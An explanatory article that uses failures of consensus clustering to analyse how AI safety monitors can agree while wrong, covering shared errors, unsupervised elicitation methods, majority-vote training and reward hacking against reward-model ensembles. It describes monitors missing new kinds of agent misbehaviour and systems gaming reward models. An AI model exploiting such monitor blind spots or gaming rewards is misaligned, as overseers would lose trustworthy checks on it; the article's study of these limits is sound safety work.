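Medical researchers use clustering to look for subtypes of a disease, and they first need to establish whether there are any. Many use consensus clustering, which clusters repeated subsamples of the patients and scores each pair of patients by how often they share a cluster. Gan and Allen (2022) report in *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* that this often gives better clusters than a single run. Each subsample typically contains 80% of the patients, so any two overlap heavily.

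The consensus can look nearly perfect even when the data have no separate groups. Researchers showed in 2014 that consensus clustering can produce apparent structure in simulated data that contain only one group. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) confirmed the problem and measured the bias it causes. In that study, single-group data were divided into 2 to 10 clusters over repeated runs. Stability was measured by the share of pairs of data points that were together in some runs and apart in others, where a low share means a stable result. The share fell steadily as the number of clusters rose, which made ten clusters look best. One reason is that with ten clusters of equal size, only about a tenth of the pairs can share a cluster in any run, so most pairs are consistently apart.

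Raw instability has the opposite bias and favours few clusters. A consensus method based on a different algorithm, non-negative matrix factorisation, favoured K = 2 on the same single-group data. Unless researchers compare their results with those from structureless data, the number of clusters they report may therefore depend on which score they use.

M3C, the method John and colleagues propose, includes this comparison. It simulates data sets that each contain one bell-shaped group but have the same correlations between genes as the real data. The correlations matter because genes that rise and fall together stretch the cloud of patients in one direction, and an algorithm can easily cut a long cloud in the same place every time. M3C runs consensus clustering on the simulated data for each K and estimates how often data from one group would look as stable as the real data. If the real data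 are not unusually stable for any K, the user has no significant evidence of clusters.

John and colleagues applied M3C to seven published data sets, most of them on cancer. It supported the published number of subtypes in one and favoured a different number in four. The original publications for the other two, one on breast cancer and one on lupus, had each reported seven subtypes, but M3C found no significant evidence of any. The strongest results had p-values of 0.27 for breast cancer and 0.15 for lupus, meaning that data with only one group would look at least as stable 27% and 15% of the time.

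The subtypes may still be real, since a test can miss weak or overlapping groups. M3C compares the data with a single bell-shaped group, so a single group of another shape might also give a significant result. On simulated data containing two to six groups, M3C's p-values were about as accurate at finding the right K as the uncorrected consensus score. A second M3C score, which measures stability relative to the single bell-shaped group, was about 10% more accurate, but it could not detect when the data had only one group. The p-values are most useful for deciding whether there are any clusters at all.

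*Mass‐Guided Single‐Cell MALDI Imaging of Low‐Mass Metabolites Reveals Cellular Activation Markers* later used M3C in this way to search for subgroups of cells based on the small molecules they contain. For each molecule, the researchers tried up to eight clusters and compared 200 runs on the real data with 200 runs on reference data. If no number of clusters had a p-value below 0.01, they concluded that the cells did not form subgroups for that molecule.

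Other researchers rely more on stability itself. *Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* used consensus clustering to divide 80 samples into two stable groups of 44 and 36 according to their proteins. It describes the groups as capturing biologically meaningful variation, but found no significant association with the animals' subspecies, sex, age class or reported health. The groups may still be real, because they could reflect a previously unknown condition. But consensus clustering can also produce stable groups like these from data with no real groups, so their stability doesn't show which explanation is correct.

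## Which of these failures carry over to AI monitors?

The main clustering failures all have a plausible counterpart among monitors, but some of these comparisons rest on argument alone and others on experiments.

| Failure in clustering | Counterpart among monitors | Support for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An objective with one best solution gives a stable clustering, right or wrong | Monitors with similar training give similar verdicts, right or wrong | Argument, with indirect evidence from experiments |
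| An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable | Monitors that pass everything always agree | Arithmetic |
| Copies of the data that barely differ hide errors | Repeated runs of one model repeat its mistakes | Experiments |
| With too few clusters, the algorithm can merge the same groups every time | Monitors file a new kind of misbehaviour under an ordinary category | Argument, and one incident |
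| Data without groups can give stable clusters | Monitors give confident verdicts on questions that have no right answer | One experiment on a related method |

### The comparison, failure by failure

A clustering algorithm that minimises an objective with one best solution will reach it from every large sample, whatever the true groups are. Developers also train language models by minimising an objective, largely on the same kinds of public text. If this training favours one way of judging a transcript, separately trained monitors will tend to learn it and agree even where it is wrong. This is only an analogy, since the clustering theorem covers one algorithm applied to samples from one source, whereas monitors can differ in design, training data and instructions. Researchers therefore have to measure how often separately trained models make the same mistakes.

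Ben-David and colleagues stress that their theorem does not contradict research on stability in supervised learning, where an algorithm learns from labelled examples. The objective there counts errors against the labels, so a solution that scores well is useful even if another sample would have led to a different one. A good K-means score shows only that points lie close to their centres. AI monitors fall somewhere between these two cases. Their training includes human judgements, so their agreement on familiar material may reflect what people would have decided. There is less reason to expect this on a new kind of transcript.

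Rerunning a single monitor is like a stability test that barely changes the data. The monitor's training and blind spots stay the same, so a mistake that comes from them will recur. Ding's experiment, in which GPT-4.1 often repeated the same wrong answer, directly supports this. Rewording the prompt is also usually a small change, though it can have large effects. As with clustering, a change can be too large. If the new wording changes the question, a different verdict is little evidence about the first one.

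The comparison with too few clusters is more speculative. A monitor's instructions fix its categories in advance, often just "pass" and "flag". If a new kind of misbehaviour looks more like routine work than like anything the instructions describe, every monitor may pass it. Repeating the test would not reveal the mistake, just as K-means with two clusters can merge the same two of three groups on every run. The attack that Anthropic's monitors would have missed fits this pattern, but that is one case at one company. Mourer and colleagues addressed the problem in clustering by looking for stable groups inside each cluster. Operators could similarly look for distinct groups among the transcripts that every monitor passed.

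### Where the comparison breaks

Monitors start with some knowledge of what misbehaviour is, because they learn from text that people wrote and partly from examples that people labelled. This gives them an advantage over clustering algorithms such as k-means, which has only the positions of the points.

AI monitors' verdicts also have fixed meanings, unlike cluster labels. If two monitors give opposite verdicts on the same question about the same transcript, at least one of them is wrong, whereas clustering the same customers by age and by spending can produce two different groupings that are both useful.

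Finally, questions about behaviour usually have a correct answer. An agent either deleted the files or did not, whereas the number of clusters in a data set can depend on how finely someone wants to divide it. This advantage is smaller for questions such as when someone should step in, where human annotators disagreed badly.

These differences make agreement among monitors more promising than stability in clustering, but monitors could still agree for reasons other than the facts. Researchers have tested a similar possibility in work on what language models know.

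### Searching for truth by consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

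1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes the obvious difference in their last word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each text a probability of being true.

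Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

Searching for consistency apparently led CCS to something close to the truth. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten data sets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, while CCS stayed above 82%.

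Like a clustering algorithm, CCS finds two groups but doesn't determine which one is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one. Its objective also doesn't specify what distinction the groups should reflect, which turned out to be the more serious problem.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the objective perfectly. For example, h could be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for the rest. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that says "Yes" to every question, like a monitor that passes everything, also gets a perfect score. The subtraction in step 3 makes that last solution harder to reach.

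The proof shows that wrong solutions exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, many of them with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested CCS, K-means with two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most. Each method had to separate positive film reviews from negative ones. All three did well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and K-means and PCA sorted the prompts by the last word instead. CCS did the same in many, but not all, of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

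In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. All three methods now followed Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. CCS no longer split into two kinds of result across its 50 runs. Disagreement between runs would have warned a user of the problem with the random words, but here the runs were consistent and the answers were still wrong. K-means can fail in the same two ways, by jumping between solutions or by settling on a single wrong one.

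Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the result with the best score, as careful users of K-means do. But any property can get a perfect score, so choosing the best run does not select for truth.

CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would have. This is evidence that different methods can converge on whatever is most prominent in the same data, even when only one of them, CCS, uses the logic of negation. Because both methods read the activations of the same model, the result is weaker evidence about monitors built on different models.

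Comparing methods did help in another experiment, where Alice gave wrong answers only about companies and the prompt explained that she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers, but K-means and PCA mostly stayed accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy with Chinchilla differed clearly between three natural phrasings of the prompt, especially for K-means and PCA. A user without labels would have seen that the phrasing changed the answers, but not which phrasing was best.

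Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human text, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more consistency rules may therefore exclude features that track random words without excluding those that track a character's opinion.

Labels do not automatically solve this problem either. Researchers often train truth probes on texts in which the model answers honestly. The model's answer always matches the correct answer in these texts, so researchers cannot tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies this ambiguity in a controlled game and recommends training probes on labelled examples of both honesty and deception, where these exist.

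### Newer attempts to do without labels

Later methods for drawing out a model's knowledge without labels, known as unsupervised elicitation, have been much more accurate. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α × (how well each label can be predicted from all the others) − (number of logical contradictions)

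α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, relabels one item at a time, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score. It occasionally keeps a change that doesn't, but does this less often as the search goes on.

ICM was nearly as accurate as training on true labels. On TruthfulQA it reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for true labels and 63.0% for CCS. In checking solutions to school mathematics problems, it reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1% for true labels and 67.0% for CCS. In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, it reached 68.0%, slightly more than the 65.5% from training on crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues were so surprised by the results that they removed the true labels from their files and repeated the experiments, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code.

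Coherence can therefore track correctness closely. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to supervision already in the model, which has learned from a vast amount of human text. In their theory, choosing the most coherent set of answers works well if the model's expectations are a good approximation to how the true answers arise. K-means lacks such expectations. Whether coherence indicates correctness then depends on whether the model already understands the subject, which coherence cannot establish.

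*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, provides some support for this explanation by testing simpler methods. In one, the model labels some examples, then labels again with those labelled examples in its prompt. This gave about the same accuracy as ICM's labels with much less computation, so ICM's elaborate search may matter less than what the model had already learned.

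Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. A whole panel of monitors could fail in the same way if the operator's definition of misbehaviour differs from the usual one.

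ICM can fail in the same way as a monitor that passes everything. It can give every item the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. When comparing responses, ICM almost always did this unless it was given the rule that if A is better than B, B cannot be better than A. It rarely did this on TruthfulQA. A similar rule would be harder to write for monitoring, because most transcripts of an AI agent have no natural opposite.

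In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy. They tried a range of methods, including CCS and the simpler relabelling method, on data with three features that real monitoring is likely to have.

In some data, another property was more prominent than truth. The researchers took political statements that fact-checkers had rated and asked whether each was factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions found in the data. In a test on mathematics problems, the researchers added a character's agreement to one of two solutions, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation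 usually changed accuracy by less than five points.

On other data sets, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. The score was the chance that a random safe sequence would rank above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. The only method to exceed 0.75 was a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with a model of 8 billion. A little information from an unrelated task could therefore help more than a large amount of unlabelled data, but not reliably.

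The last challenge corresponds to data without clusters. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, but all gave the opinions scores about as extreme as those for the mathematics. Mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean that the mathematics and opinion scores were equally spread out. The mixture is artificial, but it shows that a method's confidence need not fall when a question has no right answer.

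Combining many probes by majority agreement helped with some of these problems but did not reliably solve any. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, such failures may go unnoticed until one has serious consequences, because nobody has the labels that would reveal them.

### When verdicts shape the system

An AI system can change in response to monitors' verdicts if its developers train it on them or use them to choose between versions. Clustering doesn't have this problem, because running a clustering algorithm doesn't change the data points.

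Researchers have studied it by training models on majority votes. *SeRL* (2025) describes the basic procedure. A model writes several answers to a question, the most common answer is treated as correct, and training rewards every answer that matches it. The goal is for one answer from the trained model to be as good as the original model's majority answer.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if a model's most likely answer earns the reward and training continues, the probability of that answer rises to 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered. The wrong answer wins a large enough vote, so training raises agreement to 100% and lowers accuracy from 35% to zero. If the correct answer had been at 40% instead, the same training would have made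 the model right every time. Training on majority answers can therefore improve overall results when most majorities are correct, while making the remaining errors permanent.

Experiments have shown this gap between agreement and accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on problems from a mathematics competition, once with majority votes and once with true answers. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy did not rise with it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. The agreement rate alone would not reveal the collapse, because it would keep rising throughout.

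Several remedies treat weak agreement as a warning. *RESTRAIN* (2025) penalises all the answers when too few of them match. Low agreement is good evidence of a problem and a more dependable signal than high agreement, but this method cannot detect a strong majority that is wrong. Another remedy rewards rare answers to keep the model from settling on one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a fixed bonus of this kind works if it is added before the training algorithm rescales the rewards, but not if it is added afterwards.

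Wrong votes do not always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checked answers, and looks for a component shared by the errors across a whole batch of problems. Unrelated errors partly cancel out because they push a model in different directions, but a shared component pushes it the same way every time. Wen and colleagues' largest experiment was also encouraging. They used ICM labels to train a reward model, which scores responses during training, and then used those scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant whose reward model had learned from human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, another Anthropic reward model produced the final scores, so any errors the two reward models shared would not have shown up.

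### Errors that averaging cannot remove

A system can learn to score well with a reward model without becoming better. One response is to average several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because some errors were common to every model in the ensemble. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recounts their finding that differences between the models helped more if they arose before the final stage of training than if they arose only during it.

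Afrin and Shihab give this a mathematical form. Their judges are reward models or language models that give numerical scores. In the simplest case, each judge's score for a response is the true quality plus a shared error c and an individual error uⱼ, all independent and with an average of zero. The individual errors have equal variance, a measure of their typical squared size. For J judges:

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

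expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) × Var(u)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Adding judges shrinks only the individual part of the error, and the shared part does not affect the disagreement.

If five judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, their average score has an error variance of 0.20 and their expected disagreement is 0.80. If instead 0.9 of that variance is shared by all five judges and 0.1 is individual, the average score has an error variance of 0.92 and the expected disagreement is 0.08. The judges in the second case disagree a tenth as much, but their average score has more than four times the error variance.

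The scores alone cannot distinguish a response's true quality from an error that all the judges share. If the true quality were lower and the shared error higher by the same amount, every judge's score would be unchanged. This result concerns numerical scores, but two monitors that wrongly pass the same transcript also show no disagreement.

Selection makes shared errors more harmful. If a developer generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score across the judges, they will tend to pick one that the judges overrate. For bell-shaped errors with no constant bias, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the average score. This limit is zero for a single response. For 32 responses, it is about 1.2 standard deviations of one judge's error for the panel with individual errors, and 2.5 for the panel with shared errors. The same reasoning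 suggests that if a company trains several versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version's flag rate will tend to make it look better than it is.

Afrin and Shihab tested this with five reward models, which chose among 32 answers that a small language model gave to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging the five scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although the 32 answers included at least one correct one for about 37%. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and also reduced overestimation. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores chose correct answers significantly more often than the plain average. The models were small and the test covered essentially one task, so the figures may not apply to larger monitors.

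Checking the panel against one stronger model does not establish whether the judges share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two references can correct for this if their errors are unrelated, but that is hard to ensure. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

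## What can be proved from unlabelled verdicts alone?

### What disagreement proves

When two monitors give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on a transcript, exactly one of them is wrong. If they differ on a share d of the transcripts, their error rates therefore add up to at least d, and the worse monitor is wrong on at least d/2 of them. This assumes only that each transcript has a correct verdict.

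The error rates can add up to more than d because the monitors can also be wrong together. Rearranging a formula for agreement given by Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, yields the exact relation:

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and e₁₂ is the share of transcripts on which both monitors are wrong. A shared error counts towards both error rates but causes no disagreement, so the formula subtracts it twice.

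The two independent monitors in the worked example differ on 4.2% of the transcripts, so the worse one must be wrong on at least 2.1%. Each is wrong on 2.18%. The bound is this close to the true rate only because the monitors are rarely wrong on the same transcript, about 80 times in 100,000. The bound also doesn't separate misses from false flags, so an error rate of 2.1% could consist entirely of false flags or include a miss on every one of the 1,000 bad transcripts.

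A slightly stronger bound applies to models that one algorithm produces from independent training samples. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, show that the average error rate of such models is at least

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If two of them typically disagree on 32% of items, their average error rate is at least 20%, compared with 16% from the simpler bound. Madani and colleagues tested this estimate by training pairs of classifiers on separate halves of a training set. When they chose the training examples at random, the estimate was too low, as expected of a lower bound. When they chose examples that were hard to classify, it was closer to the true error rate than the usual method, cross-validation, which tests each classifier on the labelled half it was not trained on. Disagreement can therefore be a useful estimate as well as a bound, but it gives no information about an algorithm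 that always gives the same answer.

### Why agreement proves nothing comparable

Suppose someone takes the true answer key and reverses it on every transcript where the two monitors agree. The monitors' verdicts stay the same, but every shared correct verdict becomes a shared error and every shared error becomes correct. In the worked example, this has the following effect:

| | True answer key | Key reversed where the monitors agree |
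|---|---|---|
| Transcripts on which the monitors differ | 4,201 | 4,201 |
| Shared errors | 80 | 95,720 |
| Each monitor's error rate | 2.2% | 97.8% |

The company sees only the verdicts, which fit both answer keys equally well. Reversing the key on only some of the agreed transcripts gives error rates in between. The verdicts alone are therefore consistent with any average error rate for the monitors from d/2 to 1 − d/2, here from 2.1% to 97.9%. More agreement widens this range, and complete agreement extends it to 0% to 100%. Adding monitors doesn't narrow the range if they are all unanimous, because the key can be reversed in the same way for any number of them.

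An average error rate of 97.8% is absurd for a serious monitor, but the reason for thinking so has to come from outside the verdicts, such as from tests on cases with known answers. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, make a similar point about two copies of a neural network trained with different random seeds. The copies could in principle disagree on anything from none of the items to twice their error rate, but Jiang and Baek found that disagreement and error were remarkably close. They observed this in certain networks and could not have established it from unlabelled verdicts.

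A modest assumption about the monitors is not enough either. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what a panel of language models reveals about the base rate if their errors can depend on one another in any way. Let θ be the base rate, and let f₁ and f₀ be the frequencies of each pattern of verdicts among bad and good transcripts. The observed frequencies are then

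observed = θ × f₁ + (1 − θ) × f₀

If f₁ and f₀ both equal the observed frequencies, the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. This happens when the monitors' verdicts are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Assuming that bad transcripts attract at least as many flags as good ones doesn't rule this case out, because the two rates can be equal. The base rate is therefore not identifiable, even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues also prove that a 95% confidence interval that is valid in all these cases must run from 0% to 100% at least nine times out of ten.

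Useful bounds become possible once an external check establishes a monitor's minimum accuracy. Suppose a monitor is known to catch at least 80% of bad transcripts and pass at least 98% of good ones. If it flags 2,780 of 100,000 transcripts, Chen and colleagues' formulas put the base rate of bad transcripts between 0.8% and 3.5%. The true rate in the example is 1%.

### Listing every possible evaluation

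Corrada-Emmanuel turns the logic of disagreement into a systematic test. The idea is to list every combination of accuracies that is consistent with the observed verdicts and check whether any of them is good enough. For two monitors, the simplest version works like this:

1. Count how many transcripts each monitor flagged and passed.
2. Assume some number of bad transcripts.
3. List how many correct flags and correct passes each monitor could have, given its counts.
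4. Check whether both monitors could meet a required standard.
5. Repeat this for every possible number of bad transcripts, and raise an alarm if the standard is never met.

If a monitor flags four of ten transcripts and passes six, those counts reduce the possible combinations of the numbers of bad transcripts, correct flags and correct passes from 286 to 35. There are 35 because zero to four of the flags and zero to six of the passes can be correct (5 × 7), and those two numbers determine how many transcripts are bad. For example, if three flags and one pass are correct, eight transcripts are bad, three of them correctly flagged and five wrongly passed. The remaining combinations still include one in which every verdict is correct and one in which every verdict is wrong.

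Comparing two monitors can rule out more. Suppose monitor A flags eight of ten transcripts and monitor B flags two of the same ten. To meet the standard, each monitor must be right on more than half of the bad transcripts and more than half of the good ones. A passes only two transcripts, so it can meet the standard only if at most three are good, which means at least seven are bad. B flags only two, so it can meet the standard only if at most three are bad. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one monitor fails the standard, whatever the true answers are.

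With this standard, the alarm goes off when the two flag counts differ by about half the number of transcripts or more. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024), three language models checked 281 answers to arithmetic problems and flagged those they classified as incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 234, Claude Haiku 146 and Mistral Large 27. Only the counts for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large differed by enough to trigger the alarm.

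The answer key shows that the alarm was right. Mistral Large caught only 11% of the incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 48% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku met the standard on both kinds of answer. But when Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compared Claude Haiku with either of the other two, the alarm did not go off, even though the other model was failing.

Full agreement can never trigger the alarm. If two monitors give the same verdict on every transcript, all of those verdicts could be correct, and both monitors would then meet even the strictest standard.

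The version based on counts can also miss total disagreement. If two monitors each flag five of ten transcripts but never the same ones, their counts are identical, so the alarm does not go off. But on each transcript one of the two must be wrong, so they cannot both be right more than half the time. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an extension that compares verdicts item by item and would catch such a pair.

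Another example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, in which a judge could prefer either answer or call a tie. The judges were GPT-4 and the majority vote of the researchers who created the data set. GPT-4 called a tie three times and the researchers ten times. Differences like this proved that at least one judge was at most 46% accurate on at least one of the three verdicts. This upper limit was far above the lowest accuracy measured against the votes of other human experts, which was about 14%, for GPT-4 on ties.

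Corrada-Emmanuel stresses that the alarm has no false positives but doesn't identify the failing judge. The method also assumes that each question has a correct answer. If a question has none, an alarm may show a problem with the question instead of the judges. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of comparisons in the data set that the 25 comparisons came from.

Rare misbehaviour also makes the alarm harder to use on coding agents. Suppose a broken monitor passes all 100,000 transcripts and another monitor flags 2,780 of them. The alarm does not go off, because both monitors would meet the standard if no transcript were bad. The broken one would have made no errors, and the other would have wrongly flagged only 2.8%. One transcript known to be bad would be enough to show that the broken monitor fails the standard.

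### How large can shared errors be?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies the errors that agreement hides. It uses "false agreement" to mean that two models accept the same false claim. Two monitors falsely agree when they both pass a bad transcript, because each accepts the false claim that the agent behaved well.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. The share that both accept is then

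FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the worked example, each monitor misses 20% of the 1,000 bad transcripts. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 40. With an error correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 120, although each monitor still misses 20% overall.

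Even without knowing the correlation, the two error rates limit the overlap. These limits are called Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If one monitor accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share that both accept can be anywhere from 0% to 5%. If their errors are independent, that share is 0.5%, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better monitor's errors. If the share is 5%, disagreement exposes none of them. We can therefore infer little about how useful one monitor is as a check on the other from their accuracy alone.

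These formulas describe shared errors, but we cannot use them to detect shared errors without labels because the error rates are unknown. The lower Fréchet bound is also often useless, since it is zero whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

### Certifying some shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that models share some errors. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement must be at least that high.

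Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The false agreement rate is 10%, but the floor is only 6% because the other 4 pairs produce no joint contradiction. Typically, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one in these pairs, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip.

A shared flip produces the same verdicts as a shared correct answer. When both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are right if "larger" is true and have flipped if it is false. Gorbett and colleagues use this to prove that the rate of shared flips is not identifiable from verdicts alone. Their proof applies the label-reversal argument to pairs of claims.

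They also prove that the floor is the best possible lower bound without further assumptions. The best upper bound is the share of pairs in which the models accept at least one claim in common, since all of those could be errors. That bound is too loose to be useful. For model outputs, its median ranged from 71% to 94% across the data sets, while actual false agreement ranged from 2% to 33%.

Most agent transcripts have no natural opposite, but a claim about a transcript does. An operator could ask each monitor, in separate prompts, whether the agent broke a particular rule and whether it followed that rule. Two monitors that answer yes to both questions share an error. But a monitor that passes everything would consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second, so its misses would not raise the floor. The guarantee holds only if exactly one claim in each pair must be true.

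### How many errors did the models share?

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five data sets covered simple factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and film reviews. They could not calculate the floor for the misconceptions data set, because its answers are not logical opposites.

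For each model, they compared two ways of getting a verdict. One was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The other was a probe trained on labelled claims to read the answer from the model's activations. They used both a mass-mean probe, which compares the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe, which fits a boundary between the two groups.

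The models' direct answers leaned heavily towards "Yes", which inflated both false agreement and the floor. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by making each model accept claims as often as its probe did. After this correction, a median of 8% to 37% of the claims that a pair of models jointly accepted were false, depending on whether the data set was passages, text inferences or film reviews. The median floor, computed without labels, was that at least 2% to 11% were false. On the simple factual statements, the false share was below 3%, so agreement was a good guide.

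The floor certified 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the corrected answers, and 5% to 77% of it in the probes' verdicts. The lowest figure came from mass-mean probes on questions about a passage, where 73% of the shared errors were shared flips. The probes were trained on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers. The floor generally certified more when they were trained on only one claim in each pair. A low floor is therefore weak evidence that monitors share few errors, because training monitors to be consistent can lower the floor without making them more accurate.

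Other label-free estimates were not safe substitutes. An estimator that assumes conditional independence produced an upper limit on false agreement, but actual false agreement on film reviews exceeded that limit for most pairs of models.

Reading activations with mass-mean probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Nearly all of the reduction came from greater accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap from correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labels, while the models answered without any training for the task.

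### Does pairing different model families help?

Operators often hope that models from different developers will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing families did reduce the error correlation, but it made little difference to false agreement:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
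| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula for false agreement explains why. Correlation accounts for only about half of the overlap, so a modest reduction in correlation lowers false agreement by about one percentage point. A small loss of accuracy can cancel that. Two families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pair, but false agreement with logistic probes was still 8.4% for both.

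Individual pairs differed far more, with false agreement between 0.5% and 29%. On the factual statements, the pair with the least correlated errors had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, while the best pair had 0.6%, because the less correlated models were also less accurate. An operator choosing a second monitor therefore needs to consider both its accuracy and the errors it shares with the first, and the developer's name is a poor guide to either.

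These experiments used fixed claims, most of them short compared with an agent's transcript. Gorbett and colleagues did not test models judging another model's output, and they think errors may be more correlated in that setting.

### Finding the shared errors

The floor shows that shared errors exist, and the pairs it counts show where some of them are. To look for the rest, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how likely they were to be false. One method, which used no further labels, put first the claims on which either probe was least confident. Reviewing the top 10% of this ranking found false claims 23% of the time, compared with 10% for a random selection.

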